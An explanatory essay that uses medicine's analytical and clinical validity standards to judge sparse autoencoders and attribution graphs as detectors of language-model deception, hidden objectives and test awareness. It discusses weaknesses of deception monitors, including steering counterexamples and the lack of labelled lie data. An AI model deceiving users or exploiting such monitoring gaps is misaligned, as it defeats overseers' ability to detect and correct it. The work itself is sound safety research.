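# Analytical validity and clinical validity of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

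## How medicine validates a test, and what the two interpretability tools do

Analytical validity and clinical validity are two standards for judging a medical test. Analytical validity is how accurately and repeatably the test measures the substance or signal it is meant to measure. Clinical validity is whether the result identifies or predicts the condition the doctor cares about. A test can do well on one and badly on the other, so each needs separate evidence.

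Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are tools from interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Here they are applied to language models, which produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. A sparse autoencoder breaks the model's internal numbers into a long list of candidate concepts, only a few of which are active at any moment. An attribution graph shows how such concepts influence one another to produce the model's answer to a single prompt. Much of the interest in these tools comes from safety, because developers want to know whether a model is deceiving its users, pursuing a hidden objective, or recognising that someone is testing it, and they may not be able to tell from its text alone.

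A developer who uses either tool for that purpose is running a test in roughly the medical sense. Medicine has established terms for judging tests, and doctors learned some of their caution from a treatment that killed people while the measurements looked good.

### Validating a medical test

The usual American definitions come from the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary with explanatory chapters by the Biomarker Working Group of the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health. The two agencies made common terms a priority in 2015 because unclear and inconsistent definitions were making scientific evidence harder to judge. The distinctions are older than this glossary. *Introduction to ACCE*, a guide to evaluating genetic tests, lists analytic validity, clinical validity and clinical utility as separate components, using terms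 from a government advisory committee on genetic testing.

BEST defines a biomarker as a characteristic that is measured as a sign of a normal process, a disease process or a response to treatment. Blood pressure and the amount of a particular protein in urine are examples. Validation is difficult mostly because a biomarker does not measure how a person feels, functions or survives. BEST counts the materials, the measurement procedure and the criteria for interpreting the measurement as parts of a test, so a test with flawless chemistry can still be bad if its criteria are wrong.

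The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016) defines analytical validation as establishing that a test's accuracy, precision, sensitivity, specificity and similar characteristics are acceptable under a specified protocol. Accuracy is closeness to the true value, and precision is agreement between repeated measurements. The definition adds that analytical validation "is not validation of the item's usefulness". *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry*, a position paper on clinical trials, likewise notes that analytical validation often involves no patient samples and does not necessarily show what a result means clinically. It also reports as a problem that researchers often run biomarker assays in trials without proper analytical validation, draw a clinical conclusion from the results, and then cannot take the biomarker any further.

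Clinical validation establishes that a test acceptably identifies, measures or predicts the thing of interest. For a diagnostic test, evaluators compare its results with a reference diagnosis. Clinical sensitivity is the fraction of people with the disease who test positive, and clinical specificity is the fraction of people without it who test negative. Both terms have a second meaning in the laboratory, which causes much confusion. A chemist calls an assay sensitive when it detects very small amounts of a substance, and specific when it does not react to other substances. An assay could detect a protein at one part in a billion and still miss half the patients with a disease, if those patients do not produce the protein.

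To interpret a positive result, a doctor needs the test's positive predictive value, the share of people testing positive who have the disease. This depends on how common the disease is, as well as on sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and a clinic tests 100,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. The test correctly flags 90 of them but also flags 5% of the 99,900 people without it, or 4,995, so fewer than 2 in 100 positive results are correct. If 20,000 of the 100,000 have the disease, the same test gives 18,000 true positives and 4,000 false positives, so about 82 in 100 positive results are correct.

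Clinical utility is a further step, because even an accurate test may add nothing to what the doctor already knows. Under the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's definition, a test has clinical utility if using it in a particular way improves patients' health on balance, or tells doctors something that helps them diagnose, treat, manage or prevent a disease. *Analytical Methods for Fluid Biomarkers in Alzheimer's Disease* calls this the most critical and challenging phase, since the test has to add to the doctor's own judgment and leave patients better off than standard practice would.

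All of this holds only for a given context of use, a statement of how and for what purpose people will use the tool. For example, prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is a protein in the blood, and its level is traditionally considered abnormal above a cut-off of 4.0 nanograms per millilitre. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* reports a pooled estimate, from a review of PSA screening, of 21% sensitivity and 91% specificity at that cut-off, so the test misses about four in five cancers but raises few false alarms. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the diagnostic accuracy of prostate-specific antigen (PSA)* pooled 14 studies of patients who already had symptoms and found 93% sensitivity and 20% specificity at the same cut-off, so the test catches nearly every cancer but wrongly flags four in five men without one. The 14 studies disagreed widely, so the second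 pair of figures is rough, but the reversal is too large to ignore. BEST also gives PSA a role in monitoring men already diagnosed with prostate cancer.

BEST calls a tool "fit-for-purpose" when its level of validation is sufficient for the proposed use. To decide this, evaluators specify the biomarker, the particular test, the purpose and the setting, then assess the benefits and risks of using the test there. These benefits and risks determine how much evidence they need. Data from exploratory and discovery studies are typically not enough, and a tool that is fit for one purpose is not automatically fit for another.

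According to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, very poor analytical performance necessarily reduces a diagnostic test's clinical performance. If two laboratories get different numbers from the same blood sample, a doctor can't rely much on either number to assess the patient. But good analytical performance doesn't guarantee good clinical performance, as a common blood test shows.

### A precise blood test with a misleading result

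Doctors use haemoglobin A1c, or HbA1c, to diagnose and monitor diabetes. Glucose in the blood slowly and irreversibly attaches to haemoglobin, the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen. Red cells live for about 120 days, so HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with glucose attached, reflects a person's average blood glucose over the past two or three months. In *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes*, the American Diabetes Association Professional Practice Committee (2025) sets the diagnostic threshold at 6.5% and asks for a second abnormal result unless the patient's high blood sugar is already unmistakable.

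HbA1c is very good as a measurement. The committee describes the assay as well standardised and says a person's readings vary little from day to day, whereas glucose changes with meals, stress and illness. Bakhtiari, Timbrell and D'Almeida (2025), in *Abnormally Low HbA1c Caused by Hemolytic Anemia*, cite guidelines under which the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of repeated measurements, as a share of their mean) should be below 1.5% within a laboratory and below 2.5% between laboratories. They say laboratories can achieve this. For a patient at the 6.5% threshold, the stricter limit is a standard deviation of less than 0.1 percentage points.

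Bakhtiari and colleagues' own patient was a 17-year-old boy whose HbA1c was 2.8%, far below the normal range of 4 to 6%. Only the comparison with his fasting glucose, a normal 92 milligrams per decilitre, revealed that this result was misleading. He had haemolytic anaemia. Antibodies were destroying his red cells early, and the young cells replacing them had not had time to collect much glucose. Bakhtiari and colleagues class the destruction of red cells as a "pre-analytical" factor, meaning one that acts before the sample reaches the machine. The haemoglobin in the tube did carry little glucose, but it no longer reflected three months of blood sugar, so a more precise assay would have given an equally misleading result.

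Unlike that boy, the patients in *Factors that interfere with the HbA1c result* did have diabetes, which makes their cases more worrying. A 54-year-old woman had an HbA1c of 2.6% and a glucose level of 176 milligrams per decilitre during an episode of haemolysis. Two months later, after the haemolysis had ended, her HbA1c was 7%. A 76-year-old man had an HbA1c of 9.8% at a routine check. A month later, ten days after a transfusion of other people's red cells, it was 5.6%. The committee's range for prediabetes begins at 5.7%, so he would have seemed healthy from that result alone.

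Three case reports don't show how often this happens, but the American Diabetes Association considers the problem well enough established to recommend that doctors diagnose from plasma glucose instead when a patient has a condition that may alter the turnover of red cells. It also distinguishes this problem from interference with the assay, which happens when, for example, an unusual variant of haemoglobin affects the result of a particular laboratory method. A better method can eliminate interference, but it wouldn't have helped the man with the transfusion, because his blood no longer had the usual relation to his diabetes.

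### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

HbA1c is an unreliable indicator of diabetes in a minority of patients, whom doctors can often recognise. There is a worse example in heart medicine, where the link between the measurement and the condition was real, but patients died after doctors acted on it.

Ventricular premature beats are extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. According to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, having more than ten an hour after a heart attack strongly predicts an increased risk of sudden death. Several drugs suppress these beats, and it was reasonable to suppose that suppressing them would prevent some of the deaths. That reasoning uses the beats as a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in during a trial for how patients feel, function or survive. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this with encainide, flecainide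 and moricizine (also called ethmozine).

The trial's design made its result unusually hard to explain away, because every patient on active treatment had already responded to a drug. By March 1989 the investigators had recruited 2,309 heart-attack survivors with six or more premature beats an hour, and had tried the drugs on each of them while a portable recorder counted the beats. In 1,727 of them (75%), one of the drugs suppressed the beats. Only these patients entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to receive the drug or a placebo.

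According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died over an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The death rates were 7.7% and 3.0%, a relative risk of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths and cardiac arrests from arrhythmia, but there were 33 among patients on the drugs and 9 among those on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

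BEST says that all three drugs markedly increased mortality, which slightly overstates the evidence on the third, moricizine. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) summarises the follow-up trial of moricizine in 1,325 patients. The investigators stopped the trial early because of excess deaths among patients taking moricizine in the first 14 days of treatment. The drug showed no benefit in the long-term phase. Forty-nine patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest from arrhythmia, against 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.40).

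The recorders counted the premature beats, the beats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed the beats, so a better recorder would not have saved anyone. The mistake was to treat a correlate of death as a substitute for it. Patients with more premature beats die more often, but this comparison of patients as doctors find them doesn't establish that lowering the count with a drug makes a patient safer. BEST suggests that the drug's effect can differ from what the correlation predicts because treatments have several mechanisms of action, or unanticipated "off-target" effects, that affect the outcome by another route. It concludes that a correlation between biomarker and outcome across individuals is necessary for a valid surrogate but not sufficient.

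Surrogates can work, however. Lowering HbA1c is a validated surrogate for reducing the small-vessel complications of diabetes, and regulators have approved drugs based on it. Validating a surrogate generally takes a clear mechanistic rationale and, in most cases, several randomised trials in which the effect on the surrogate predicted the effect on the outcome. BEST relaxes the requirement for trials in some cases where the biomarker lies directly in the disease pathway, as the loss of kidney function does in kidney disease. A plausible mechanism without that directness, such as the one behind CAST, is weaker support.

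This negative result also has a context of use. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the drug's current role, accepts the warning against flecainide for patients like those in CAST, but argues that doctors also applied the finding to patients the trial didn't study, including those with heart muscle disease and stable coronary disease.

### Activations and superposition

In a language model, researchers measure lists of numbers called activations. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The two main components of each layer are attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at each token separately. After each layer, every token has an activation, a vector that is often thousands of numbers long. It contains whatever the model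 has computed at that token so far and carries forward.

A single unit in a model may respond to several apparently unrelated things, and a concept may be spread across hundreds of units. A researcher therefore usually cannot find out whether a text is in French, for example, by looking up one unit's value.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents properties as directions in activation space and uses more directions than the space has dimensions. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere with one another. The model can tolerate this interference because few properties matter at any one token.

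Suppose an activation has two numbers, and three properties have directions spaced evenly around a circle: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). A property present with strength 2 adds twice its direction to the activation. We can read a property back by taking the dot product of the activation with the property's direction (multiplying matching entries and adding the results) and treating any negative answer as zero.

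| Properties present, each at strength 2 | Activation | Reading along d₁ | Reading along d₂ | Reading along d₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (2, 0) | 2 | −1, so 0 | −1, so 0 |
| First and second | (1, 1.73) | 1 | 1 | −2, so 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two numbers can represent three properties without error if only one property is present at a time. If two are present, the readings identify the right pair but at half strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel and the information is lost. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, which allow a vast number of directions to be nearly at right angles to each other, so any two interfere only slightly. Sparse autoencoders are based on this picture, though how well it fits large models is still being researched.

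### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a large stock, one can try to recover the stock from examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that attempts this. It approximates each activation x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

Each dⱼ is a direction that the SAE has learned, and zⱼ is a number, zero or positive, that says how much of that direction the present activation contains. One such unit, with its direction and its value, is a latent. The full set of m directions is the dictionary, and m is usually several times the length of x and sometimes vastly more. The SAE has two halves. An encoder computes the values z from x, and a decoder multiplies them by the directions and adds up the result. (Most versions also add a constant vector, which makes no difference to the idea.)

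Training adjusts both halves, over a very large number of activations, to make the following quantity small:

loss = ‖x − Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term, the squared error, is the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the latent values multiplied by λ, which the researcher chooses. The directions have a fixed length, usually 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the directions to compensate.

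An SAE whose dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), can rebuild the activation x = (3, 4) exactly in two ways. It can use the first two directions with values 3 and 4, or the third alone with the value 5, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.7 with two latents and 0.5 with one, so training favours the single latent. The loss is lowest, at 0.4975, when that latent's value is 4.95 instead of 5, because the change adds 0.0025 in squared error but removes 0.005 in penalty. This understatement of values is a known side effect of the penalty, and some later designs drop the penalty and instead allow only a fixed number of latents to be active at once.

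Neither term of the loss depends on what a latent means, and the training data have no labels marking a passage as French, legal or deceitful. After training, a person or another language model reads the passages on which a latent takes its highest values and writes a short description, such as "text about bridges". This description is called a feature label, and the property inside the model that the latent is supposed to stand for is called a feature. A low loss does not show that this property exists or that the label names it correctly, so both must be tested empirically.

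### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE learns to reconstruct an activation at one place in the model, which describes the activation but not how the model computed it. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, also using a large set of latents of which few are active. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from the model at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and several later ones, so one latent can represent something that the original model may build up in stages. If researchers substitute the transcoder's latents for every MLP and keep the original attention, they get a replacement model.

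An attribution graph is a diagram of that replacement at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the latents active at each token, and the candidate next words. An arrow shows how much one node directly adds to or takes away from another. The graph also has error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. If a prompt asks for the capital of the country Kyoto is in, the graph might have an arrow from the token "Kyoto" to a latent labelled "Japan", and another from there to the output "Tokyo". This would suggest that the model identified Japan as an intermediate step. A full graph is too dense to read, so researchers prune the weak connections and group similar latents by hand. They also usually hold attention fixed at the pattern it had on that prompt, so the graph doesn't show why the model attended to one token and not another.

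### Linear probes and steering

Research on these tools often uses two simpler techniques, one as a competing method and the other as a check. The first is the linear probe, a classifier that researchers train directly on activations with labelled examples. They might collect activations from a thousand honest answers and a thousand deceptive ones, then fit a vector w and a constant b so that the score w·x + b is high when the activation x comes from a deceptive answer and low when it comes from an honest one. Researchers must choose what to look for before training a probe, which they don't have to do with an SAE, but the probe is then trained specifically to detect that property. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that separates the two sets of examples, but not that the model uses that information, or that the information is about deception rather than some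 accidental difference between the sets.

Steering is an intervention in which researchers change a latent's value, or add a multiple of some direction to the activation, while the model is running, and observe the effect on its output. If raising a latent labelled "French" makes the model switch to French, that is evidence that the direction helps cause the behaviour, which correlation alone could not show. But steering has a problem similar to the one BEST describes with drugs. A change in the model's behaviour might come from the property the researcher meant to alter or from another that changed with it. In the two-number example, adding 2 × d₁ to an activation raises the reading along d₁ by 2, but also lowers the readings along d₂ and d₃ by 1 each, because the directions overlap.

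Researchers can measure how closely an SAE reconstructs activations, whether a second training run produces the same latents, and how well a replacement model matches the original. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the model deceives, hides an objective or recognises when it is being tested. How far do good results on these measurements support a claim that the tools can detect those properties?

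## What is measured, and what it is taken to indicate

Suppose a developer is monitoring a model with a sparse autoencoder. The model tells a user that its code has passed every test, and at one token in that message the value of a latent labelled "deception" rises from 0 to 6.3. The developer reports that "the deception feature fired". That statement contains five claims, and each can be false even if those above it in the table are true.

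| Link | Claim | Evidence that would support it | Kind of validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | The model computed this vector at this layer and token | A direct reading from the running model | Analytical |
| Latent value | The vector contains 6.3 units of the latent's direction | Reconstruction fidelity; similar latents from separate training runs | Analytical |
| Feature label | The latent stands for deception | Correct predictions, from the label alone, of which new passages activate the latent | Borderline |
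| Role | The model uses what the latent represents to produce its answer | Interventions with suitable controls | Analytical, though steering can be borderline |
| Disposition | The model is deceiving the user | Agreement with an independent determination of whether it is | Clinical |

The activation is the most reliable step in the inference, because the computer holds its exact values. But the developer chose which layer and token to examine, and might have found nothing with a different choice.

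The SAE's encoder computes the latent's value. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that researchers usually check a dictionary by how closely its directions align with known ones, which doesn't test the encoder. A dictionary could contain an accurate direction for deception while the encoder gives that latent a value of zero whenever the model deceives someone.

Even if a latent's value and label are correct, the model may not use the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience, where researchers can read an object's category from activity across much of a person's visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. The paper also separates causal relevance (changing a component changes the behaviour) from causal role (what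 the component does). Changing the developer's latent would alter the answer whether the latent helps the model mislead the user or helps it notice a misleading statement and add a caveat.

The developer can't determine from the dictionary whether the model is deceiving the user. The developer has to find out by other means whether the tests passed and, if they didn't, whether the model had that information.

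Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies and drew similar distinctions. They count a label as weakly supported if the only evidence is selected passages that activate the latent, and as better supported if the label also predicts how the latent responds to passages chosen to mislead. On their scale, the strongest evidence that a latent diagnoses something includes tests on new kinds of data, a comparison with other methods given the same labelled examples, and checks that no accidental clue explains the result.

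### A working rule

A test of a link is analytical if it requires only the model and the dictionary, and clinical if it also requires an independent determination of the safety-relevant property. Reconstruction fidelity is therefore an analytical measure. The fraction of known lies on which a latent is active, which is the latent's clinical sensitivity, is a clinical measure.

In an experiment on medical images, reconstruction barely distinguished trained networks from untrained ones, while a test against outside information, the anatomical labels, did so easily. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) compares SAEs trained on two image models with SAEs trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The SAEs reproduced 59% to 92% of the variance in the random networks' activations, against 65% to 94% for the trained models.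 At identifying the anatomy in a scan, the random networks scored only 0.61 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The trained models' original activations scored about 0.91, and the best SAEs kept over 90% of that performance.

Those labels described the scans, however. A claim about deception describes the model, which makes the rule harder to apply to feature labels.

### Feature labels

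The label "deception" can mean that the text is about deception or that the model is deceiving someone. The label is accurate in the first sense if the latent is active on a novel about a con artist, a news report about fraud and an essay on lying. A researcher can test this by checking whether the label predicts the latent's value on new passages. This test is analytical because it requires someone to judge what the passages are about, but not whether the model is honest. A test of the second sense is clinical because it requires both deceptive and honest answers from the model, and an independent way to tell which are which.

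Evidence that a latent tracks the topic of deception can easily be reported as evidence that it tracks the model's own deception. To distinguish the two, researchers can ask the model for an honest summary of a story about a swindler. The latent should activate if it tracks the topic and stay at zero if it tracks the model's own deception.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, note that automatic labels can score well on random structure, and that predicting when a latent is active doesn't establish its causal role. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, recommend blinded experts and negative controls for judging the output of interpretation methods. They cite a study of an inherited heart disease in which biologists blindly reviewed an algorithm's top candidates for gene interactions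 alongside mid-ranked and random ones. People who rate feature labels could also work blind, with labels from unrelated latents mixed in as controls.

### Causal effects under steering

Steering seems to test analytical validity when a researcher changes a latent and measures the probability of some word, because this requires only the model and the autoencoder's dictionary. If the reported outcome is that the model lied more, someone also has to determine which outputs were lies, and that requires the same outside information as a clinical test.

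The steering experiment still doesn't measure clinical validity, because it tests a model with edited activations, while the developer wants to know whether a latent that rises to 6.3 without intervention indicates deception. Steering can't establish the latent's clinical sensitivity or specificity, so it is mainly useful as evidence about the latent's role.

Researchers also make the reverse inference, from a latent's correlation with a behaviour to what an edit will do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested this on four combinations of model and SAE. In one of their examples, a model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 34.9%. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed this. Setting the latent ranked 23rd to zero raised the probability to 40.3%, although the edit was only a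 quarter as large. They chose this example after seeing the results, but their overall figures point the same way. For single latents whose removal had some effect, predictions from a linear probe got the direction of the effect right in only 17–35% of cases. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activations, got it right in 91–97%. (The probe's figure may look worse than it is, because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change at all for a latent that is inactive there.)

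Guo and colleagues also prove, more generally, that ordinary prompts cannot determine the effect of an edit that pushes the activation in a direction in which it does not naturally vary. These prompts show how the output changes only along the directions of natural variation, so without further assumptions the edit's effect could have any size and either sign.

An edit can even work by a route that the model never normally uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample of this kind from Makelov and colleagues, which a small calculation can reproduce. Suppose an activation has two numbers, (a, b). The number a is 1 when the model is deceptive and −1 when it is honest, but no later part of the model reads it. Later parts do read b, and a positive b makes the answer false, but b is 0 on every ordinary prompt. A researcher finds the direction v = (0.71, 0.71), which correlates perfectly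 with deception, and copies the amount of v from a deceptive prompt into an honest one:

- The deceptive activation (1, 0) has a reading of 0.71 along v, and the honest activation (−1, 0) has a reading of −0.71.
- To make the readings match, the researcher adds 1.41 × v = (1, 1) to the honest activation.
- The result is (0, 1), so b is now positive and the model answers falsely.

The intervention did exactly what the researcher predicted, but whatever makes this model deceptive on ordinary prompts is somewhere else.

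An intervention that has no effect can also be misleading. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region disrupted singing at once, while permanent damage to it caused only temporary problems. Language models can also compensate when a component is removed, so the lack of an effect does not prove that the model wasn't using it.

### Assumptions behind causal claims

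In Makelov and colleagues' counterexample, the researcher wrongly assumes that the edit doesn't open a new route to the answer. Evidence identifies a cause only under assumptions that rule out the alternatives, and Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that interpretability papers regularly leave such assumptions unstated. Economists are expected to state them so that others can challenge them, and Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same.

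An initial audit covered ten deliberately chosen papers on circuits, SAEs, probing and related methods, which a single coder classified. No paper had a section dedicated to identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. None tried to falsify an assumption, and three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five presented a validation metric, such as the effect of removing a component, as support for a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumed. Three more did this in part. The other two, which kept the metric and the assumption separate, were both critiques of existing methods.

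Two people then independently coded 30 papers. Nineteen papers substituted a metric for an assumption when Lin and Liu resolved disagreements in the papers' favour, and 26 did when they resolved disagreements against them. The coders' agreement on this question was 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even on the lenient count, all six SAE papers made the substitution, compared with two of the seven papers on activation patching (copying activations from one prompt to another). Activation patching had already attracted published criticism.

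Lin and Liu consider their most robust result to be that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section on assumptions. This result is much weaker than it sounds, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as venue and year, and so could not know what sections the papers contained. The evidence comes from the first ten papers, which had a single coder. Lin and Liu say they cannot tell from their samples how common the problem is, and that the exact counts depend on the coding rules.

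Their logical point doesn't depend on the counts. If steering a latent changes behaviour, the latent's direction is causally relevant. The change does not show that the dictionary's directions are the ones the model uses, rather than one of many equally good sets, or that the latent is a single feature rather than a blend. They ask researchers to say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain what happens to the conclusion if an assumption fails.

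Joshi and colleagues ran a similar pilot study on 186 claims from 50 papers. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, for example because a paper used "encodes" to describe a correlation. They concede that such verbs may only be a convention of the field. Both audits partly measure word choice, so the direction they agree on is more believable than either set of numbers.

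Under the working rule, most of these gaps concern analytical validity. A paper could follow Lin and Liu's advice and establish exactly how a model uses a latent, yet still contain no evidence that the model deceives anyone.

### Where the medical analogy fails

No published work seems to apply the terms analytical validity and clinical validity to sparse autoencoders or attribution graphs, so their use here is an analogy. The closest work, *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026), proposes a clinical science of AI models with 15 subdisciplines. Jeong classifies interpretability as the anatomy and physiology of models and says that systematic diagnostic practice is largely missing.

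Papers on medical AI draw similar distinctions. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) scores AI treatment plans for how well they match medical guidelines. The scores were repeatable across two runs on 19 rheumatology cases, but the paper leaves open whether they track quality or harm. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) separates the question of whether an explanation reflects the model's decision process from whether the highlighted feature causes disease.

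The medical analogy is imperfect, partly because a laboratory can check an HbA1c assay against a blood sample with a certified value, whereas nobody has a certified list of the features in a large language model. Researchers do know the activations exactly, so they can measure reconstruction error without a reference sample. To measure how well an SAE recovers features, they have to make artificial data with known features planted in it. Lamsiyah and colleagues report one such experiment, in which an SAE recovered 98.4% of the 128 planted features when it kept 20 latents active, but only 23.4% when it kept 50. Nobody knows the correct number of active latents for a real model, so a good score on artificial data is only modest reassurance.

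An SAE is also trained on the model it examines, which would be like building a new blood test from each patient's own blood. If the training text rarely led the model to deceive anyone, the SAE's dictionary may have no latent for deception, and the lack of a deception signal would be little evidence that the model is honest. Two models' dictionaries also have no common scale, so a value of 6.3 in one has no fixed meaning in the other. This complicates clinical validation, which normally uses many patients. A thousand answers from one model may be enough to validate a latent for that model, but for a claim about models in general, they are closer to a thousand blood samples from one person.

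When developers fine-tune the model (train it further on new data), the old dictionary will still produce values, but its directions may no longer match what the model computes. The link between a latent and the model's behaviour may also have changed. A context of use therefore has to name the model version, and a developer who fine-tunes the model needs to check the tool again.

Experiments are far easier on models than on people. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that AI systems offer access and control impossible in biological systems. A researcher can run a model on the same prompt thousands of times and change one number each time. A trial such as the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) needs thousands of patients and can harm them. Researchers can also train a "model organism", a model deliberately given a known problem,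 which would be unethical to do with a human disease.

The reference standard is much harder to obtain. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith and Chughtai, 2025) argues that researchers lack the confidently labelled examples of deceptive and honest behaviour they need to evaluate a detector. On its Alignment Science Blog, the AI company Anthropic describes one attempt to produce such examples. Its researchers asked a model a question neutrally and then again under pressure, and marked contradictory answers as candidate lies. Another model, GPT-5, then reviewed the candidates with full information about the truth, and about 25% of the labels changed. No test for whether a model is lying is as settled as the glucose measurement a doctor can use to check a doubtful HbA1c result.

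### Construct validity as an alternative

Psychologists are used to this problem, since no blood test can confirm that someone is extraverted. They ask about construct validity, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines as whether measurements accurately reflect the phenomena they are meant to measure. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists five sources of evidence for it, which would raise these questions about a deception latent:

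- **Content:** do the test cases include misleading omissions as well as outright falsehoods?
- **Response processes:** does the latent respond to deception, or just to words such as "lie"?
- **Internal structure:** do latents for related kinds of deception rise and fall together?
- **Relations to other variables:** does the latent agree with a separately trained probe without also tracking fiction or bad news?
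- **Consequences:** what happens when developers act on the result?

Some research on explanations already uses this approach. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) checks whether different measures of the same quality agree and whether measures of unrelated qualities do not. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) examines social measures built from numerical representations of text. Its main diagnostic is a related check of whether a score carries information beyond nuisance factors.

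*From Prompts to Constructs* also describes a stricter, causal view, on which a measure is valid only if the attribute is really present and changes in it cause changes in the score. HbA1c clearly failed this condition in the boy with haemolytic anaemia, whose result was low because of his red cells, not his glucose. Researchers can test the condition directly in a language model by training one copy to deceive and another to be honest, then checking whether the latent's activation differs between them. They still have to show that the first copy really deceives.

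In one respect, construct validity suits deception better than the medical division between analytical and clinical validity, because it doesn't require an undisputed reference standard at the start. Its weakness is that it combines all the evidence into a single argument. Good reconstruction, stable latents and plausible labels could together look like a strong case, even if none of them tested whether the model deceives anyone. The medical division makes that omission easier to see because it requires separate evidence for clinical validity.

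In both approaches, validity depends on context. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) follows the psychologist Samuel Messick in treating validity as a property of a particular interpretation and use of results, not of the instrument itself. Under either approach, evidence that a latent detects lies in factual answers doesn't validate it as a detector of hidden objectives.

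## How closely a sparse autoencoder reconstructs, and whether the result repeats

Before a developer relies on a latent's value, the SAE should pass two checks. Its output should be close to the activation that went in, which is roughly a test of accuracy, and a second SAE trained in the same way should give a similar reading, which is roughly a test of precision. By the usual measures, SAEs do well on accuracy and much worse on precision.

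### Four measures

Explained variance compares the SAE's error with the error from guessing the average activation every time:

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x is the real activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, x̄ is the average activation, and the sums run over many tokens. A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that does no better than using x̄ for every token scores 0.

L0 is the average number of latents with a non-zero value at a token. It does not measure accuracy, but the other scores mean little without it, because an SAE that can use more latents at once can reconstruct its input more easily.

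Explained variance treats errors in all directions alike, though later layers of the model may be sensitive to some directions and not others. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) recount in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that one researcher found SAE errors harmed a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. But follow-up work found that the gap disappeared when the random errors pointed along the difference between two real activations. Errors of equal size can therefore harm predictions by different amounts, so researchers need to measure that harm directly.

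They get one by replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction while the model is running. The model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Loss recovered puts the new loss on a scale between the original model and a model in which the researchers have set the layer's activations to zero:

loss recovered = (L_zeroed − L_SAE) / (L_zeroed − L_original)

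Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the SAE inserted is 2.2, and the loss with the layer zeroed is 10.0. Loss recovered is (10.0 − 2.2) / (10.0 − 2.0) = 7.8 / 8.0, or 97.5%.

The loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole set of predictions before and after the replacement:

KL = Σₜ p(t) ln( p(t) / q(t) )

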